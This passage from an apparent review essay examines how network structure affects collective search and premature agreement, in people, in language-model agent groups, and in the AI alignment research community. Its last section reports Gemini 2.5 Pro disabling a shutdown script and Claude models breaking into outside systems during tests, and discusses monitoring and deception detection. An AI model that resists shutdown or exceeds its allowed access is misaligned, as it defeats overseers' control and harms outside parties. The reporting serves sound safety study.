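With 100 runs per network, chance could easily explain differences of a few points, but not the gap between the ring and the complete network. The hub has one tie fewer than the ring, yet it succeeded little more than half as often. Any two agents in the hub are at most two steps apart, so a mediocre hypothesis can reach everyone almost at once. In this model, long paths between agents seem to protect the search more than having few ties does.

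Grim's agents explore only while moving towards someone else's better hypothesis, and an agent who sees none stays where she is. In a complete network everyone heads for the same point, so the group examines little of the line. Agents who also searched on their own would depend less on the network.

### Small groups with a few ties between them

In 2010, Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling studied organisations divided into tightly connected groups with a few ties between them. This compromise was meant to let each group develop its own ideas while still allowing the best to spread. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo tested the arrangement in *Group problem solving* (2024), using Zollman's bandit problem instead of a rugged one. In their version, researchers choose between two methods that succeed 50% and 49% of the time, and each researcher runs one trial per round.

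They began with random networks of 3 to 96 researchers and measured how many favoured the better method after 2,000 rounds. In groups of up to eight, sparser networks did better. In groups of 12 or more, the best density was about 0.35. After 10,000 rounds, the best density for large groups had fallen to about 0.2, and the sparsest networks did best in groups of up to 12.

So the sparsest large networks did worse partly because the runs ended too soon. Jonard and colleagues expect even longer runs to favour sparse networks more, with diminishing returns. Their result matters to any community with a deadline, but it doesn't contradict Zollman's finding about which method a community eventually settles on.

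Groups with similar averages also differed in risk. In groups of 48, about 80% of researchers on average favoured the better method after 2,000 rounds, both at the lowest possible density (0.04) and at 0.78. In the sparse groups, the share was close to 80% in most runs. In the dense groups, everyone was right in about three runs out of four and wrong in the rest. A majority vote at the deadline would therefore nearly always have picked the better method in the sparse groups, but only about three times in four in the dense ones.

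Jonard and colleagues then divided 96 researchers into clusters. After 2,000 rounds, clusters of 12 to 24 researchers did best, with about a tenth of the ties rewired at random so that some connected different clusters. This supports the compromise that Fang and her colleagues proposed, at least for a community with limited time.

### What people take from their neighbours

The advantage of sparse ties in rugged problems depends heavily on how people copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups of 100 agents, each of whom looked at the solutions of three contacts. In some groups, agents considered the best of the three solutions, and in others the most common one. In both cases, they adopted that solution only if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change. Sparse networks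 did better when agents copied the best solution, and dense networks did better when they copied the most common one.

Copying the most common solution slows the spread of a new idea. Suppose a tenth of a large, fully connected group uses the idea. An agent who looks at three random members has a 27% chance of seeing at least one user, but only a 3% chance of seeing the two or more needed to make the idea the most common of the three. Agents therefore have time to explore, and the dense network helps good solutions spread once several people have adopted them. In every network Barkoczi and Galesic tried, copying the most common of three solutions did better on complex problems than copying the best one. As with stubborn researchers in a bandit problem, a sparse network is less useful when something else already delays agreement.

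The shape of the problem also affects which network does better. In *Collective search on rugged landscapes*, Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016) compared a sparse and a complete network on 15 landscapes. The sparse network finished ahead on some. On others the complete network led early and the sparse one caught up, and on the easier ones the two differed little. The number of peaks did not explain this pattern, since two landscapes with about 1,100 peaks each gave opposite rankings. Letting agents occasionally make long jumps to random solutions greatly improved results in both networks.

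People can also use a colleague's knowledge without adopting her solution. In the paint example, a colleague might suggest a promising additive instead of handing over her own recipe. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate*, gave 16 agents different skills, which let them see different possible improvements. A line of agents did better than a complete network when agents mostly copied each other's solutions, but the complete network did better when each agent mostly asked its neighbours what they would try in its position.

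When all 16 members of a complete network could copy one another's solutions, the best solution anyone found was also worse than if they had worked alone, though the average was better. Akçakır and colleagues found that a well-connected group could get most of both benefits by exchanging suggestions first and copying solutions later. Their result suggests that a field worried about premature agreement might try changing what its members share before reducing how much they share.

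### Experiments in which sparser groups did better

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers between 0 and 100. A hidden function, plus some random noise, determined the score for each guess. Participants could see their neighbours' guesses and scores over 15 rounds. In the hardest version, a broad range of numbers scored up to 50 points, and a narrow, hard-to-find range scored up to 70.

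Fully connected groups did best when the problem had only one hill. On the hardest version, people did better in a lattice, where each participant saw only those nearby. *Learning along with others* (2013), a review from the same laboratory, describes how the best network depends systematically on the difficulty of the search.

*Complex exploration dynamics from simple heuristics in a collective learning environment* (Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez, 2019) reanalysed 205 trials from these experiments, with groups of 5 to 19 people. On the hardest version, fully connected groups explored less than average and lattice groups explored more. People generally moved further from their last guess after a low score and stayed closer after a high one. Since few of them had found the narrow hill, a score near 50 probably looked high enough to stay close to. The same groups took part in several conditions,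 so the 205 trials are not independent.

Brackbill and Centola (2020) provide stronger evidence in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics for eight trials, each on a different prediction problem. In one trial, participants predicted a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to put in a model, which allowed 16,384 combinations. Each trial compared a complete network with a ring in which everyone had four neighbours. Seven trials had ten people per network and one had 20. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model.

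After the first round, the average model in the complete networks was 69% better than in the sparser ones, because 64% of the complete networks' members had copied the best model available. By the end, the sparser network had found the better model in all eight trials. If the networks were equally good, the chance of either kind winning all eight would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or about 0.8%. The sparser networks found the best possible model in four trials, and the complete networks never did. Members of both networks spent the same share of their turns exploring, but those in the sparser networks started from more varied models, so they discovered 36% more solutions.

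Brackbill and Centola designed this experiment to match Lazer and Friedman's model, which limits what we can learn from it about people. If a participant's change made her model worse, the software restored the old one, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to get off a local peak. People in the complete networks also saw only the four best models in the group, while those in the rings saw their four neighbours' models, good or bad. The networks therefore differed both in their ties and in whether people saw a leaderboard, which directed everyone towards the same few solutions.

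Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) used a game in which players mix ingredients into a potion against a virus. A successful potion becomes an ingredient for later ones, so if everyone in a group follows one line of recipes, the group may never develop the ingredients that another line would have produced. Smaldino and colleagues report that no fully connected group overcame this problem, while more than half of the partly connected groups did. In this game, separation delays agreement and also means that each subgroup can invent ingredients that the others need.

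### Experiments in which better-connected groups did better

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people, connected in one of eight networks, searched a rugged landscape. Networks that spread information quickly did better than those that spread it slowly. The experiment is sometimes wrongly listed as evidence for sparse networks.

Smaldino and colleagues describe the best-performing networks in Mason and Watts's experiment as fully connected, but each player saw the choices of only three others. Mason and Watts kept the number of ties per player fixed and varied how many steps separated the players. Their result therefore counts against the idea, supported by Grim's simulations, that slow communication helps rugged search, but it doesn't show that people do better with more ties.

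Barkoczi and Galesic point to two features of the players' behaviour that may explain the result. Players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their neighbours used it, which resembles the rule that favours dense networks in simulations. Players in the faster networks also explored more. Barkoczi and Galesic say they don't know exactly what rules the players followed. The landscape may also help explain the result, since it was one of the landscapes on which Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu found that a complete network led early and a sparse one caught up.

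Mason (2011), in *Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks*, reports that individual and group interests conflicted in a game of the same design. A player earned more by copying others' solutions, but the group did better if its members explored. Exploration was therefore a public good, as it is among myopic researchers.

In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014) separated the search for evidence from the search for explanations. They recruited 417 people to work in groups of 16 on a detective task: predicting who would carry out a terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Participants could search for clues, pass them to neighbours, and look at their neighbours' answers. The groups were arranged in four networks that differed mainly in clustering, or how often a person's neighbours were connected to each other.

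The two most clustered networks solved the most problems. Their members knew which clues their neighbours had found, so they wasted fewer searches finding them again. But they also copied each other's answers more and proposed fewer different theories. In this task, the gain in clues outweighed the loss of theories. In Zollman's 2007 simulations, by contrast, clustering made groups less reliable. The simulated researchers run fresh trials every round, so they have no duplicated searches to avoid.

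### Taking breaks and sharing estimates

A group can also limit how often its members communicate. In 2018 Bernstein, Shore and Lazer gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some participants always saw their partners' latest routes, some never did, and some saw them only at intervals. Compared with no contact, constant contact improved the average route, but the groups found the best possible route less often. Groups with intermittent contact did about as well on average as those in constant contact, and found the best route about as often as people working alone.

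The largest improvements came when participants saw each other's routes after a period apart, presumably because they then had different ideas to combine. A research community could copy this by sharing everything at fixed dates, without permanently cutting anyone off. However, each group in the experiment had only three people, and everyone could measure a route's length exactly. In a bandit problem, a break would give researchers time to collect more data before sharing it, but the community could still drop the better method if everyone later received the same misleading results.

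Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson (2015) studied group judgment instead of search. In two experiments, they compared a complete network with a small-world network, which has fewer ties but short paths between people. Groups in the small-world network were more accurate.

Their explanation uses an identity about averages:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

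Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 90 and 130. Their average is right, although their average squared error is 467. After they talk, their estimates become 85, 90 and 95. Their average squared error falls to 117, but the variance of their estimates falls further, from 467 to 17. The squared error of the group's average is the difference between these two figures, so it rises from 0 to 100. Communication has made the individuals more accurate on average but made the group's average less accurate. This is a good reason to collect independent estimates before a discussion. However, these people are not choosing which evidence to gather, so we can learn little from this example about abandoned theories.

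### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments closely reproduces the trap in Zollman's model. The number-guessing task comes closest, because its scores are noisy and players learn only from the numbers that someone tries. But nearby numbers have similar scores, and most groups that missed the narrow hill had probably never found it. In the other search tasks, groups mainly failed to discover the best solution, rather than finding it and then rejecting it because of bad luck.

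The experiments give some support to the broader idea that people who see each other's successes can agree too soon. They also show that people's behaviour can change with the network, as when Mason and Watts's players explored more in networks that spread information faster. Zollman's simulated researchers follow the same rule in every network. If real people explore more when they are well connected, his simulations may overstate the harm of dense ties.

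A direct test would give people two options with unknown success rates, randomly assign groups to a cycle or a complete network, and count how many groups end up with the worse option. If 97% of groups in the cycle and 89% in the complete network settled on the better option, as in Zollman's simulations of ten researchers, the test would need about 156 groups in each network, or some 3,100 people, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Brackbill and Centola had only eight groups in each network, but Mason and Watts ran 256 games online, so an experiment on nearly this scale is possible.

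## Groups of AI agents and researchers who share one AI adviser

A test with 3,100 people would be expensive, but an experimenter can run hundreds of groups of AI agents and control exactly what each agent reads. These groups are also worth studying because AI agents now do some research themselves, often in teams. On EinsteinArena, a platform described in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), agents share their work and build on each other's solutions. The designers of such a platform decide which agents see whose results.

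Several experiments have varied the communication links among language-model agents. They show no consistent advantage for sparsely connected groups, but none of them reproduces the trap in Zollman's model.

### Agents that answer a fixed question

In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) compared fully connected, ring, sparse, star and hierarchical groups, usually with four agents each. The agents ran on open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They answered questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Each agent first answered alone, and then the agents exchanged answers for three rounds. Every arrangement used the same agents, questions and first answers.

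Accuracy rose in all five arrangements. Fully connected and hierarchical groups gained the most, and ring and sparse groups improved more gradually, but the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially. Groups of four are also too small for the arrangements to differ much, since each agent in a two-way ring still reads two of the other three.

In a hierarchy, whether discussion helps depends on which agents have the most influence. When Das and Roy gave the most influence to the agents that were most accurate on their own, discussion raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 5.0 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 5.4 points when they gave the most influence to the least accurate agents.

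Earlier work on "multi-agent debate", in which agents read each other's solutions and revise their own, found that groups did about as well, at a lower cost, when each agent saw only some of the others' solutions instead of all of them. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of six agents running on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, on 100 questions from each of two maths benchmarks.

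| Density | Colleagues each agent reads | Accuracy on MATH (algebra) | Accuracy on GSM8K | Saving in input text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 64.0% | 84.5% | none |
| 0.8 | 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 13–15% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 29% |
| 0.4 (ring) | 2 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 42–44% |

The accuracy figures show no clear trend, and a 2-point difference is only two questions. The saving is much clearer, because agents with fewer ties have less to read. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that accuracy on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, was highest at moderate density, and attributes this to a balance between spreading insights and spreading errors.

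In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues studied groups of eight agents in which each agent read two others. Across five benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini agents averaged 76.3% in a fixed ring and 76.9% when they read two random colleagues each round. Stopping after three rounds instead of 14 gave 77.3% and cut the amount of text by nearly four fifths. The study had no fully connected group, so it doesn't show whether sparse ties are better than dense ones.

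Agents that answer a fixed question can't fall into Zollman's trap, because the question contains all the evidence they will ever have and they don't need to keep working on an answer to learn whether it is right. This may also be why extra rounds added so little in Wang and colleagues' experiment, since a round of debate brings only more discussion of the same question, rather than new trials as in Zollman's model.

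Debating agents can still agree too soon. Li and colleagues found that once all the agents gave the same answer, they hardly ever changed it, and that sparse groups took longer to agree. In a small check on three questions, an agent was more likely to go wrong on a hard question if it read more wrong solutions. This is closer to an information cascade than to the abandonment of a theory after unlucky trials.

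### Agents that search

Some experiments give agents a problem that requires trying things out. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games for 20 rounds. In one game, a bandit problem with an unknown option, groups tended to earn more as the number of one-way ties rose from zero to the maximum of 90. With the number of ties fixed at 40, their arrangement hardly mattered.

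This is at most weak evidence against the Zollman effect, because the unknown option always paid the same amount, so no agent could get a misleading result. Agents also saw only the choices of those they were tied to, not their earnings. In another of the six games, agents could contribute to a common fund or keep their money and benefit from what others gave. Groups did best in that game when they had no ties, because seeing each other's choices helped selfish behaviour spread.

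*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts's search game with 16 agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The experiment used the same eight networks and 60 new landscapes. Long paths between agents gave no advantage, even on the most rugged landscapes.

The agents' first moves mattered more than the network. Across 480 games, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first moves were to the exact centre of the map. When He and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to start at random, the average payoff rose by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3 points. Agents who started at random did slightly better in networks with shorter paths, as people had.

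The agents also copied each other more than people did, choosing a spot close to a neighbour's last choice 77% of the time, or 86% after random starts, compared with 54% for people. By the last round they were two or three squares apart on average, compared with ten for people. A sparse network can't preserve much diversity if agents start in the same place or copy almost everything they see.

The effect of ties may also depend on how experimenters instruct the agents. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared two ways of organising communication among agents that generated research ideas. Switching between them greatly changed the variety of ideas when the agents were assigned one kind of character, but made almost no difference with another kind.

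Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, tested teams of five agents on a task closer to science: finding an equation that fits a set of measurements. They compared ring, star and complete teams with five agents working alone on 100 problems, using a small Qwen model. On average, the ring's equations had about twice the error of those from agents working alone, although the difference on a typical problem was tiny. Star and complete teams did not differ clearly from agents working alone.

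The ring also produced the least variety, typically two different forms of equation in total per problem. The complete team produced seven, and agents working alone produced eight or nine. This is the opposite of what happens in Zollman's simulations, but Shi and colleagues changed the timing as well as the ties. Agents in the ring took turns, each reading the latest answer from the agent before it, so an equation could pass through the whole ring in a single round. Agents in the complete team read only answers from the previous round.

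Shi and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing each team's final answer. When they picked the best-fitting equation from everything a team had produced, complete teams did about as well as agents working alone. When they picked only from the last round, complete teams did clearly worse. This suggests that members of complete teams often found good equations and then moved away from them. The good equations were easy to recover from a record of old ones, because the measurements had not changed. In a bandit problem, a record of old results would not help, because it would include the misleading results.

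Sharing can be very useful when agents can check their progress. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) reports that identical agents with a shared workspace solved games that independent agents rarely or never solved. It warns that communication may help less when agents can't verify intermediate results.

Agents that run real experiments come closest to Zollman's conditions. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that try to improve the training of a small language model. They can learn whether a change helps only by running it, and training results usually vary by chance. The agents share a log of results and a list of dead ends. If a good idea failed once through bad luck and went on that list, every agent might avoid it.

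The published comparison doesn't test this danger, because it removed discussion between agents but kept the shared log and the list of dead ends. Without discussion, the agents reduced the model's error score from 0.998 to 0.981, compared with 0.978 for the full system, which also ran more experiments. To look for the Zollman effect, an experimenter would have to keep some agents from seeing others' failures.

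Full sharing may be especially risky for groups made of copies of one AI model. In Zollman's 2007 model, it can be much riskier when everyone starts with the same moderate credence. Copies with the same instructions may start with nearly the same view, as the first moves in He and colleagues' experiment suggest. In a cycle, the copies would at least see different results, so a sparse network might help them more than it helps people. No experiment covered here has tested that prediction.

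### One adviser for many researchers

People who never read each other's work may still ask the same AI model what to try next. In 2024 Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned that AI tools could create "monocultures" in science, in which researchers think they are exploring widely but converge on the questions and methods that suit the tools.

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated this with 100 research teams on a random network. Each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In the main results, the value of each decision depends on nine others, which makes the problem rugged. Ten of the decisions are computational, such as how to analyse data, and the AI adviser can help only with those.

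In each round, a team does one of three things:

- With probability 0.1, it looks at its neighbours and copies the whole strategy of the most successful one.
- Otherwise, it may ask the adviser, which recommends the ten computational decisions of the best team in the whole community.
- If it does neither, it changes one decision at random within its own area of expertise.

A team keeps a change only if it improves the team's strategy. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often teams asked the adviser and how far the two halves of the problem could be solved separately. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

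The adviser reduced the diversity of strategies during the search by 25% on average. When the problem's two halves were largely separate, low or moderate use of the adviser still led to better final strategies. When the halves were more closely linked, the adviser gave little or no lasting benefit, and heavy use made the final strategies worse.

The harm comes partly from advice that doesn't fit. Suppose the leading team scores 0.8 with a screening method that suits its animal experiments. Another team, with different animal experiments, scores 0.6 with its own screening method and would score 0.4 with the leader's. It rejects the advice to switch, but loses a round in which it could have explored. Advice that fits can also do harm, by leading many teams to the same local peak too early. Fazelpour and colleagues compare this effect to Zollman's 2010 results.

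Teams with little expertise of their own gained the most. When each team could explore only five of the 20 decisions, the adviser brought a small lasting benefit. When each could explore 15, it still brought early gains, but these often turned into losses by the end.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the adviser copied a random team from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader. This helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. In the other, the adviser told each team which single computational change would most improve its strategy. This helped across a much wider range of problems and, when teams used it sparingly, preserved or slightly increased diversity. But this adviser had complete information about each team's strategy and the true effect of each change, which no real adviser has. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly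 worse but showed the same pattern.

The teams in this simulation know how good a strategy is as soon as they consider it, so an unlucky trial can't lead them to reject a good one. They can still get stuck on a local peak. The simulation therefore shows that a shared adviser can end a search too soon, but it doesn't show that one can cause abandonment in Zollman's sense.

### Whether a shared adviser makes a sparse network dense

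A shared adviser's effect depends on what it passes on. If it collects every laboratory's latest results and reports them to anyone who asks, it in effect turns a ring of laboratories into a complete network. This goes further than adding a member whom everyone sees, like one of Bala and Goyal's royal family, who shares only her own results. Fazelpour and colleagues' first adviser falls between these cases. They describe it as "global in reach but partial in scope" because it shares half of the leading team's strategy with everyone.

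An adviser that only gives its own opinion doesn't connect laboratories to each other, but it can lead them to make the same mistake. Suppose ten researchers must choose between the old treatment and a new one that is actually better, and each starts with a random credence that the new one is better. Without advice, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten start below 0.5, in which case nobody tests the new treatment.

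Now suppose they all ask an adviser whose verdicts are right 80% of the time, and they weigh its verdict correctly. If the verdict wrongly favours the old treatment, everyone's odds on the new one fall to a quarter of what they were, and only researchers who started above 0.8 still test it. The chance that nobody started above 0.8 is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Since the adviser is wrong one time in five, the chance that nobody tests the new treatment is about 2.1%.

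If each researcher instead had a separate adviser, equally accurate but with independent errors, that chance would be about one in 90,000. The difference comes entirely from everyone receiving the same error. Having fewer ties between researchers doesn't protect against this, because the error comes before anyone has a result to share.

A shared adviser can still help, because a correct verdict makes researchers slower to give up on the better theory after bad luck. By the earlier calculation for Zollman's very hard problem, this adviser would lower the complete network's total failure rate from about 11% to about 10%. Advice would help a cycle less, because a cycle fails only about 3% of the time without it, and the adviser's wrong verdicts alone would cause failure in about 2% of groups. A shared adviser could therefore remove part of the cycle's advantage even if it never passed on anyone's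 results.

Simulations could test this directly by adding an adviser to both a cycle and a complete network in Zollman's bandit model. If the adviser effectively makes the cycle dense, the gap between the two networks' success rates should shrink. In their main comparisons, Fazelpour and colleagues vary the adviser and the problem, but not the density of the human network.

Evidence from real laboratories would have to show that researchers receive similar advice and act on it. In He and colleagues' experiment, copies of a model given the same instructions made identical first moves, but a single added sentence made their first moves vary. Real researchers ask different questions and supply different background, so the advice they receive may vary too.

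A stronger test would give randomly chosen laboratories access to the same adviser at different times and record which approaches each one starts and drops. If the adviser causes their choices to coincide, laboratories with no contact with each other should begin to switch approaches together after they gain access. They might also do this because they all read the same new paper, so the comparison should include laboratories that use a different model.

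## Whether alignment forums and laboratories meet the model's conditions

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They have many approaches, including training models on examples of good behaviour, building monitors to catch bad behaviour, and trying to work out a model's goals from its internal calculations. In a bandit problem, each approach would be an arm, and a researcher who spends a year on one can't spend that year on the others.

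Alignment researchers also hear about each other's work quickly, often through two public websites. If a promising approach produced poor results for a year, its supporters might all lose confidence in it at about the same time. How serious this danger is depends on which of the model's conditions the field meets.

### How many people are choosing

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In a 2025 introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Robert Wiblin wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The Zollman effect should almost disappear in a group that large, as it did in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, because somebody is nearly always confident enough in the better theory to keep testing it.

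But hundreds of researchers may not make hundreds of separate choices, because many work for a few companies, and a company can move a whole team at once. If five research directors made all the decisions, the earlier estimate for a complete network on Zollman's very hard problem would give a failure rate of about one in four, compared with one in a hundred for 100 independent researchers.

Researchers may also start with similar opinions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) illustrate their advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with several projects they supervised in MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Newcomers who learn from the same few mentors probably pick up some of the same hunches. In the model, a large group loses most of the protection its size would otherwise give if everyone starts with the same moderate credence.

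Starting opinions in the field may become more varied as more academics join it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe concern until quite recently, but that safety research is now gaining acceptance among them.

### Weak evidence and no agreed measure of success

Present evidence makes it hard to tell which of the rival approaches to alignment works better. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviews companies' safety claims. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the evidence "far from adequate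 for confidently ruling out misalignment". If reviewers can't tell from a company's own report how well its models are aligned, they can hardly tell which of two training methods aligned them better.

In Zollman's model, though, problems are hard because results vary by chance, and everyone would recognise a success. Alignment researchers disagree about what success would look like. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, distinguishes two standards for judging interpretability research: whether researchers have learned something true about how a model works, and whether a method improves some practical result, such as catching deception. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

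Alignment researchers also care most about future systems, which they can't test yet. Nanda and colleagues recommend "proxy tasks", which researchers can try on today's models and should track progress towards a more distant goal. They warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a test full of admissions but miss real strategic deception. Larger batches protect a community from bad luck, but repeating a poor test would only make researchers more confident in the wrong detector.

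### Whether researchers learn about approaches they don't pursue

Zollman's trap arises only when all the evidence about a theory comes from people working on it. This condition fails for many alignment methods, because researchers try several methods on the same task.

Nanda's team, for instance, investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team specialised in interpretability, the study of models' internals, but it began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They had thus produced evidence for a rival method that needs no access to a model's internals.

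More ambitious aims fit the model better. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny neural networks that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is trying to understand completely. The largest one its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and have failed. Building monitors for large models provides almost no evidence about whether the 432-parameter network has a complete explanation, so if everyone stopped looking for one, that evidence would mostly stop arriving.

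### Two weeks, ten years

Some of Nanda and colleagues' advice sounds like myopic choice. For exploratory projects, they aim to judge a new direction after two weeks and abandon it unless it shows some promise. They recommend at most one extension.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a good direction gives promising results in any two-week period with probability 0.3, and a poor one with probability 0.1. A team that drops a direction after two periods without promising results will drop a good one with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If ten teams try a good direction without hearing of each other's failures, they all drop it only about once in 1,250 times. But if the other nine teams don't try it once the first has published a failure, the community loses the good direction about half the time.

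The other nine would be overreacting, however, because they would be treating another team's stopping rule as a judgment on the direction itself. By Bayes' rule, two failed periods should multiply their odds that the direction is good by (0.7/0.9)², or about 0.6, so anyone who started with a credence above about 0.62 should still think it more likely good than not.

Nanda and colleagues are not myopic in Zollman's sense either. They describe the choice between persisting and moving on as "explore-exploit", agree that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, and say a team may continue after two weeks if it consciously decides to. They argue only that the next researcher would do more good by moving towards practical work. They could be right about the next researcher, but their argument could still cause trouble if 200 people read it in the same week and each applies it to themselves.

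They also want their work to be useful within about ten years, and give particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive in two to five years. Like Rothschild's impatient seller, someone with little time may reasonably leave a good option untested. A short deadline also makes a sparse network less attractive, since slower communication uses up part of the remaining time.

### What travels through the forums

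LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum, run alongside it, is a smaller site for alignment research where only approved members can post. Posts there also appear on LessWrong, and some users complain that the bar for membership is so high that LessWrong is the real alignment forum.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with a better record count for more. Each site keeps its own score. The LessWrong page for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* shows 151 points on LessWrong and 62 on the Alignment Forum. Eight members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote the post. Staff at other laboratories also post on the Alignment Forum. Leo Gao's post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for example, announced results from OpenAI. Its page on the forum lists the top-scoring comments first.

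Ranking posts by votes can make a community denser without anyone reading more. Suppose 100 researchers each read five of the week's 50 new posts. If they choose at random, any two of them will have half a post in common on average (5 × 5/50). If they all read the top five, they will have five in common. Everyone then sees the work of the same five authors, just as everyone observes the "royal family" in Bala and Goyal's model.

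The score conveys voters' opinions without their reasons. A reader can't tell from 151 points how many voters checked the argument, how many liked the conclusion and how many recognised the authors. This resembles the testimony models, in which listeners count bare assertions as evidence. But the posts often contain experiments, code and detailed criticism, so the forums mix data with opinions. No study covered here has measured which of the two leads researchers to switch approaches.

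Researchers can exchange technical results quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Someone then posted an improved version, the R-lens, on LessWrong. In October Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined that improvement with their own and released the result as the J++ lens, with code, a demonstration and a LessWrong post. Defenders of wide sharing hope for this kind of progress, in which each group improves on the last one's tool.

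Researchers at different organisations are also connected through joint papers and job changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, MIT and Harvard. Bilal Chughtai is listed on that paper under Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and by December 2025 he was a co-author of DeepMind's post.

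### What laboratories keep back

Laboratories read all of this and decide what to share in return. Some of what they publish is unflattering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The company found three of them in a first search but did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

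Anthropic also withholds evidence. It published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), with a section on the scope of the redactions, while Jurkovic and colleagues worked from an internal version. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside researcher relying on the public evidence would therefore have underestimated how much work monitoring still needs.

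(In a bandit problem, bad news about an arm drives people away from it. News that a laboratory's monitoring is weak might do the opposite and persuade more people to work on monitoring. The model has no room for this, since its researchers want to use a treatment that works and have no interest in repairing one that doesn't.)

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact parts of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The terms were different by the following month, at least for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the report. The reviewers saw extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.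 The reviewers concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might plausibly have crossed one of its early warning thresholds.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted a similar arrangement when they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). These reviews give the public a trusted reviewer's conclusion without the data behind it, so outsiders must again rely on testimony, though it is better informed than a vote count.

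Companies may see even personal writing before it is published. Joe Carlsmith wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) when he left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, for a job at Anthropic. He showed it to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself.

Secrecy makes the field a different kind of network from the sparse ones that helped in Zollman's simulations. In a cycle, everyone both shares and receives results. A laboratory that reads the forums but withholds its own results can still be misled by other people's unlucky results, while its own lucky results can't help them. In Wu's model of withholding, this arrangement helped the group that withheld results and hurt the rest.

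### Sparse autoencoders

The clearest recent case of researchers leaving an approach after disappointing results is in interpretability. It involves both the sparse autoencoder technique and the larger goal of explaining everything a neural network does, which many researchers hoped the technique would help achieve.

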